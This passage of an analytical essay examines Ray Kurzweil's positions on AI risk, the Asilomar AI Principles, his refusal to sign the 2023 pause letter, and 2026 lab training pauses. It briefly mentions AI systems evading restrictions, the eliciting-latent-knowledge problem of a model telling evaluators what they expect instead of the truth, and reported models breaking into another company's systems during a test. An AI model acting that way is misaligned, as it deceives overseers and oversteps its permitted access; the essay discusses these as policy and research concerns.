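The comparison is weaker on enforcement and containment. The NIH could make its grants conditional on safety, but companies build the strongest AI systems largely with private money. Biologists could also do useful work with bacteria that never left the laboratory, whereas AI companies want as many people as possible to use their products. Kurzweil's point about a billion or two billion hands therefore weakens his comparison with 1975. A capable AI system might also look for a way around its restrictions, which a weakened bacterium can't do. Kurzweil had made much the same point in 2005, when he doubted that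 any purely technical measure could contain a greater intelligence.

In 2014, Kurzweil suggested clearly defining each AI program's mission and building in encrypted safeguards against unauthorised use. Such safeguards would hinder a thief or a hacker but do little about an AI that had the wrong goals to begin with. He thought there was time to devise ethical standards, since even his early estimate for human-level AI, 2029, was fifteen years away.

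### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, held an AI conference at the same place. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a Saturday morning talk by Kurzweil in a session on how to create human-level AI. That afternoon he joined Musk, Bostrom, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and others on a panel about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

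The conference produced 23 guidelines, the Asilomar AI Principles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers first collected views from existing reports and condensed them into a draft list. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, added new ones and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on each version and kept only principles that at least 90 percent supported. Kurzweil signed the principles, and GeekWire named him among more than 800 early supporters.

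Six years later, Kurzweil (2023) described his part more grandly. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, a letter about the proposed pause in AI training, he wrote that he had been "actively involved in the creation of guidelines" for ethical AI. The Institute's account makes that plausible, because every participant was invited to comment and vote, but it does not name him as a drafter, and he was not on either organising committee. He was one of well over a hundred contributors, and in 2024 he wrote only that he had "attended."

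Seven of the principles bear most directly on his views. In the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) they come to this:

- **5, Race Avoidance:** teams developing AI should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety.
- **7, Failure Transparency:** if an AI system causes harm, people should be able to find out why.
- **8, Judicial Transparency:** an autonomous system that takes part in judicial decisions should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit.
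- **18, AI Arms Race:** countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.
- **21, Risks:** planning and mitigation must be in proportion to the expected impact of AI's risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones.
- **22, Recursive Self-Improvement:** strict safety and control measures must apply to AI designed to improve or copy itself in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or quantity.
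- **23, Common Good:** developers should create superintelligence only to serve widely shared ethical ideals, and for all of humanity rather than one state or organisation.

Principle 22 is the closest in the list to the rules on replicating nanobots that Kurzweil had praised in 2000. It is less specific than those rules, which named particular designs that engineers should not build. It requires "strict safety and control measures" without specifying them.

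Most of the other principles are just as general. The organisers hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals" (Future of Life Institute, *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter*, 2017). They did not require signatories to do anything specific, whereas the biologists of 1975 had told laboratories which experiments needed an air lock, and the NIH then made compliance a condition of funding.

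The philosopher Patrick Lin, who also signed, raised some of these difficulties in an interview with Conn (2017), *Patrick Lin Interview*. He asked what principle 21 means by a "commensurate" response. The answer depends heavily on how one measures risk, because a tiny chance of an enormous catastrophe can dominate any calculation that multiplies probability by damage. On principle 23, he said people would first have to agree on common values. He thought such norms were much better than nothing, but expected "a rough ride" if they were the main defence.

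Lin was struck by Kurzweil's remark on the superintelligence panel that, in Lin's paraphrase, even perfect AI would leave "a social and political problem to guard against abuse of that power." Later in the interview, Lin credited a similar remark to another panellist, the writer Sam Harris. But in an informal transcription in the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, Kurzweil asks the audience to imagine that technologists had built the safest possible AI while the political system became "totalitarian and evil."

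This is one of Kurzweil's better arguments. An AI that does what its owner wants is dangerous if the owner is a tyrant, so solving alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend) would not be enough. But the argument relies heavily on political institutions, and he did not seem to expect much of governments. In a September 2017 interview, *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job* (Lev-Ram, 2017), he said that governments' power was decreasing because of social networks and economic trends, and he called biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI "potentially existential risks." If governments are losing power, it is unclear who would enforce principle 22 or 23 against a company that ignored them.

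### What had changed by 2024

In June 2024 Kurzweil adapted part of the "Peril" chapter of *The Singularity Is Nearer* for another TIME essay. Some sentences are almost the same as in 2014. He still thought that better governance and social institutions were the most important safeguard, and that people had a moral imperative to realise AI's promise while limiting its peril. But he sounds more worried in the later essay.

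In 2014 he had presented the wide spread of AI as a reassuring fact. Now he presented it as a goal, writing that "we should thus work toward a world" in which AI's powers are widely distributed, so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. The later wording is better because billions of people can use AI without having any say over how companies train it.

He also paid far more attention to war. He stressed that AI is "dual-use," meaning the same system can serve peaceful and military ends. A drone that delivers medicine to a cut-off hospital could later deliver a bomb. An AI told to stop an incoming nuclear attack would need some discretion over how to do it, and it is hard to say how much it could have while remaining under human control.

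Kurzweil had signed the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons and still praised it, but he doubted that a ban on them would work. He asked whether people would want their own side to obey a ban if an enemy did not. He noted that every major military power except China had declined to endorse the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and that China later said it supported a ban only on use, not development. The slow pace of diplomacy supports his doubt so far. Lin mentioned in 2017 that the United Nations had just agreed to convene meetings on the subject, and a Future of Life Institute news item reported that in September 2026 ministers and UN officials were still calling for treaty negotiations to begin. But his argument has the same limit as when he used it against Joy, because it counts against disarming unilaterally, not against a verified treaty.

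Kurzweil's general view of rivalry had moved closer to Joy's by 2024. In 2000 he had treated competition as a reason to press on. In 2024 he wrote that superintelligence could give a country a decisive military advantage, so governments would be tempted to race for it and might neglect safety as they did. He still thought it very difficult to restrict any fundamental AI capability usefully, and the only ways he offered to stop the race were cooperation and gradual regulation.

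Kurzweil's biggest concession in the essay is that people would be unable to fully understand most decisions of a superintelligent AI, whatever explanation it gave. He compared it to a Go program far better than any human. Even if the program could explain its strategy, the best player in the world would not entirely grasp it. He still praised the principles on transparency, and wrote that the voluntary commitments American AI companies made in July 2023, and President Biden's executive order later that year, closely reflected them. (Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) California's legislature recited all 23 principles in a nonbinding resolution (text on LegiScan).

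Bill Hibbard, who had reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book, raised a related problem within weeks of the Asilomar conference. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he called principles 7 and 8 "much too narrow" because many actions of advanced AI would be too complex and subtle for people to notice. Under principle 7, people should be able to find out why an AI caused harm, but they won't ask for an explanation if they can't perceive the harm.

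Kurzweil put his hope in a line of research called "eliciting latent knowledge," which aims to make an AI reveal the relevant information it has instead of telling people what they want to hear. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, set out the problem in 2021 with the example of an AI that guards a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and fixes a photograph of it in front of the security camera, a person watching the screen still sees a diamond, but the AI's internal calculations may register the theft.

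Developers could try to train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" by rewarding answers that human checkers mark as correct. But the AI could earn these rewards either by reporting what its own calculations indicate or by predicting what the checkers will believe. The two approaches give different answers only when something has fooled the checkers, who then reward the wrong one. Researchers are looking for a method of training or inspection that produces the first behavior and not the second.

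If this research project succeeded, it would help with the Go problem, because someone who could not follow a superintelligence's plan might still be able to ask whether the plan would kill anyone and trust the answer. That makes it much better suited to the danger than the encrypted safeguards of 2014, which were mainly meant to keep intruders out. But Kurzweil did not say what people should do if superintelligence arrived before the research succeeded.

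He ended by calling for people to be "cautiously optimistic." The European Union's AI Act encouraged him, as did the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries pledged in 2023 to prioritise safe AI development. He also recalled that most people around him in childhood thought nuclear war almost inevitable, and wrote that humanity had found the wisdom to refrain. That is some evidence that people can live with a terrible technology. But the scarcity of the materials needed for nuclear weapons, which Joy had pointed to, and the threat of retaliation also helped restrain governments. Both work less well against software that a small group can copy.

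### Barcelona and after

Kurzweil's spoken remarks since the 2024 essay have been more optimistic. In March 2025 he appeared by video at a technology conference, in a session billed as a conversation with Jeremy Kahn, the AI editor of Fortune (MWC Barcelona, 2025). According to a machine transcript on the site LifeArchitect, *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he said that "the risks of AI are real" and that people must take them seriously, but that he believed they were doing so. His example was that AI models were making up facts less often. He added that AI would greatly strengthen people's defences against the dangers it brings, a point he had also made in the essay.

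The interviewer asked Kurzweil why he was so sure that a superintelligence would not turn hostile. Kurzweil said he was "not totally optimistic" and mentioned superpowers that might use AI to control people. But he thought past technologies had done much more good than harm, and cited the rise in life expectancy from 35 in 1800 to nearly 80. When the interviewer asked again whether people would lose control of these systems, he replied that "information is actually getting more positive" and that as people create more problems, they gain more powerful methods for dealing with them.

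This doesn't answer the question. A model that makes fewer factual mistakes is a more reliable source, but that doesn't mean people can stop it from doing something they don't want. An AI with bad goals would be more dangerous if it had an accurate picture of the world. His point about more powerful methods is more relevant, but he gave no example of one that would keep such a system under control. Live answers deserve some allowance, and Kurzweil had dealt with the subject much better in print nine months earlier. But he did not return to those arguments in his other recent remarks either. MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reported that, accepting an award at MIT in October 2025, he said again that the threats were real and that people were taking them seriously, and concluded that "we are not doomed to fail" at controlling them. The comments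 that Fortune published in November 2026 are about people expanding their minds and don't mention danger.

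## Why did he decline to sign the 2023 pause letter?

Kurzweil signed the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles in 2017, but he declined to sign its more demanding open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in 2023. The letter is dated 22 March, the same month OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months.

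The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to cover all the key companies. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt." The signatories also asked for lasting measures, such as AI regulators, official tracking of large pools of computing power and legal liability for harm that AI causes. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

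### A two-paragraph reply

Kurzweil answered in two paragraphs, which he dated April 2023 on his website. Singularity Group (2023), a company he co-founded to promote new technology, issued them as a press release on 9 May. Koetsier introduced him as a Google director of engineering in *Ray Kurzweil says no to AI research pause*, but Google did not issue the reply.

Kurzweil gave three reasons for not signing. He said that the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical, that those who agreed to a pause might fall far behind companies or nations that did not, and that AI had tremendous benefits to offer in medicine, education, renewable energy and many other fields. He thought people could address the signatories' worries "in a more tailored way" without hindering AI research.

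There is little reason to think Kurzweil was speaking for his employer, Google, because he had made much the same case against relinquishment in 2000, twelve years before Google hired him. Google did stand to lose from a pause, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had already declined to commit to one (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*).

### Was the threshold too vague?

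Kurzweil had a point about the wording. "More powerful" could refer to a model's size, the computing used to train it or its test scores, and these do not always rise together. The Future of Life Institute itself used more than one of these meanings. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter's date, described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4." It then said that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, and suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

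Lawmakers later set thresholds of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25, and a California law of 2025 covers models above 10^26. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25, between the European and American thresholds. So the Institute could have included a specific threshold in the letter, and Kurzweil could have proposed one.

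Computing power is an imperfect measure of a model's ability, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computing. Over several years, increasingly capable models would fall below a fixed threshold, but this problem matters much less over six months.

The letter was vaguer about how the pause would end, a point Kurzweil did not mention. The signatories asked for "at least" six months and for protocols that would make AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt, but nobody in 2023 knew how to show that a large language model met that standard. Anyone who took it literally would have had to extend the pause for years.

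### What happens to a lab that pauses alone?

A simple example of the coordination problem has two labs, A and B, which can each pause or continue training. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A trains** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If lab B pauses, lab A gets 4 by training and 3 by pausing. If B trains, A gets 2 by training and 0 by pausing. Whatever B does, A does better by training, and the same is true for B. Both labs therefore train and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from pausing together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it fairly describes what worried Kurzweil.

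Suppose a government imposes a fine that lowers a lab's payoff by 3 if it trains. If B pauses, A gets 1 (4 − 3) by training and 3 by pausing. If B trains, A gets −1 (2 − 3) by training and 0 by pausing. The same is true for B, so both labs do best by pausing. The government moratorium proposed in the letter would serve the same purpose. Pichai drew a similar conclusion from the same problem, telling an interviewer there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved." Kurzweil described the problem but did not mention the letter's proposed solution.

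But Kurzweil wrote of "corporations or nations," and a government can fine only the labs in its jurisdiction. If B is abroad, A pauses and gets nothing while B trains and gets 4. Governments would then need a verifiable agreement with each other, and in the spring of 2023 they were not close to one. Koetsier also found it hard to see how anyone could agree on a global moratorium and enforce it.

The Institute replied that six months was too short for others to catch up. Later events support this fairly well, since Google and Anthropic took most of a year or longer to release models that rivalled GPT-4. Kurzweil's own rule of thumb also supports it. If machine intelligence doubles every year, as he wrote in 2005, a lab that makes no progress for six months falls behind by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4, which is a disadvantage but hardly "far behind."

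The Institute also denied that anybody "wins" by developing AI that may be uncontrollable. If that is right, the payoffs in the table are wrong. Suppose instead that a lab that trains alone gets only 2, because it has to live with the dangerous system it built, and that each lab gets 1 if both train. A lab should still train if it expects its rival to train, since 1 is more than 0, but it should now pause if it expects its rival to pause, since 3 is more than 2. The labs could then both pause without the threat of a fine, as long as each had good reason to believe the other's promise.

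A lot therefore depends on how dangerous lab leaders think the next model is. In 2023, few of them seem to have thought that a model somewhat stronger than GPT-4 could ruin the lab that built it, and the models released in 2024 did not prove them wrong.

### The cost to medicine, education and energy

Kurzweil's list of benefits covers much more AI work than the pause would have stopped. The Institute wanted to pause only the largest training runs, and it asked researchers to spend the time making existing systems more accurate and reliable. It wrote that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on the use of systems already on the market. A hospital could have kept using the AI it had, and chemists looking for better battery materials could have kept training specialised models, which need far less computing than GPT-4 did.

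His argument is stronger if he meant general-purpose models. A more capable model can help a doctor, a teacher and an engineer at once, and nobody can list all its uses beforehand. Holding it back for six months would have delayed those uses and left some people worse off. But the loss would have been at most about half a year of progress at the frontier, and probably less, because researchers could have kept improving their methods. Whether the delay would have been justified depends on how much safer it would have made later systems, and neither Kurzweil nor the Institute offered an estimate of that.

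Kurzweil also did not say what his "more tailored" approach would be. The letter contained several measures that might have suited him, including independent audits, liability and public money for safety research. He could have endorsed these while rejecting the moratorium, since none of them requires a pause. The research on eliciting latent knowledge that he praised in 2024 is more specific than anything in his reply, but it does not establish when a lab should stop.

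### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, three weeks after the press release with Kurzweil's reply, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence for people to sign. It says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The listed signatories include "Ray Kurzweil, Principal Researcher and AI Visionary, Google."

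It is unclear whether he signed in time for the launch. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names fifteen notable signatories, and he is not among them. Nor is he among the names visible in the Internet Archive's 31 May copy of the list on the Center's site. Neither absence proves much, because the archived list breaks off at a "Show More" button, and a reader complained in *Statement on AI Extinction*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the Center had published no new signatures since at least the day before the announcement. He may therefore have signed before his name was published. The signature is probably genuine, because the Center confirmed each one by email or personal contact.

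### Can he sign one and refuse the other?

Many leading figures who signed the extinction statement had not signed the pause letter either, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Altman, the most prominent of them, had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause," which is close to Kurzweil's remark that "more nuance is needed."

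These positions are consistent. The statement ranks a danger but names no remedy, so a person can sign it and still think a particular remedy is badly designed. The Asilomar AI Principles do not require a pause either. Kurzweil had distinguished between broad and fine-grained relinquishment since 2000, and he evidently considered the letter an example of the broad kind.

The case against him starts with the letter's first paragraph, which quotes an Asilomar principle he had endorsed. Under that principle, people should plan for advanced AI and manage it "with commensurate care and resources." The signatories then state that "this level of planning and management is not happening." Kurzweil could have answered that the planning was adequate, or that something other than a pause would improve it, but he did neither. He had also endorsed the principle that developers should cooperate to avoid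 cutting corners on safety. That principle is needed because of the coordination problem, so it is odd that he treated the problem as a reason to carry on.

His objection to the letter's vagueness is also awkward, because he supported the Asilomar principles, which are themselves general. He could fairly reply that a statement of aims can be general, but a lab that has to stop training needs to know exactly which runs are covered.

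The 1975 precedent is harder for Kurzweil to explain. The Institute cited that year's conference on recombinant DNA as proof that scientists had paused before and that their field had later flourished. Kurzweil had praised the guidelines that followed that pause, and in 2005 he had allowed for similar moratoriums if they were short and well defined.

That proviso is his best defence. The biologists of 1974 named the experiments they wanted stopped, while the Institute asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, whose details OpenAI kept secret. But this is an objection to the letter's drafting, and a numerical threshold would have fixed it. His refusal is therefore consistent with what he had signed, but incomplete. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war should be able to name at least one thing the labs ought to do differently, and he names none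 in his reply.

The letter may also have been less of a literal plan than Kurzweil assumed. Pichai took it as "a conversation starter," and a fair number of signers did not expect a pause. They hoped it would give companies an excuse to slow down and push regulators to act sooner.

### What happened instead

No pause took place. The labs went on to train models far more powerful than GPT-4.

The Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand on 22 October 2025, according to its newsletter. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in." The statement later gathered more than 71,000 signatures. It is unclear whether Kurzweil signed it, and no comment by him on it has come to light. MIT SHASS reported his remark at MIT that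 people are "not doomed to fail," but he made it earlier in October 2025, so he could not have been responding to the statement.

Labs did begin to pause training in 2026, briefly and on their own. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. The incidents also prompted an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. Some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. By September, major developers backed the idea of a slower pace, while policymakers remained divided, according to White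 in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

In November Anthropic went further, without an incident to prompt it. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

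Amodei's reasoning is close to Kurzweil's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He argues that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first and that its benefits are so great. Yet he concludes that developers must slow down. So a person can accept most of what Kurzweil wrote about rivals and benefits and still want the labs to slow down.

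*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. If the gaps are that small, the Institute's assurance that nobody can catch up in six months is much weaker now than it was in 2023.

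The benefit looks small by comparison. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, puts the median estimate at only two or three days' postponement of dangerous capabilities, perhaps slightly more. That is about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting, while Anthropic's other research continues. The estimate leaves out any benefit from improving Anthropic's security and alignment in the meantime, which was the purpose of the delay. Still, a lab that gives up six weeks in a close race to postpone dangerous capabilities by a few days is in much the position that Kurzweil described.

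Kurzweil treated the lack of an agreement as a reason not to pause. Lifland accepts that coordination is the obstacle, but he wants a pause partly to get an agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, negotiate hard, and resume only if the talks failed. Nobody has tried this, and a rival might use the time to catch up.

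Anthropic also adopted a measure similar to the tailored approach that Kurzweil mentioned but did not describe. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using it in research on more capable successors. It can still train and sell models during the wait. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. That is several times the effect of the six-week training delay. Amodei wants a law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days initially, which Lifland expects would delay the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively.
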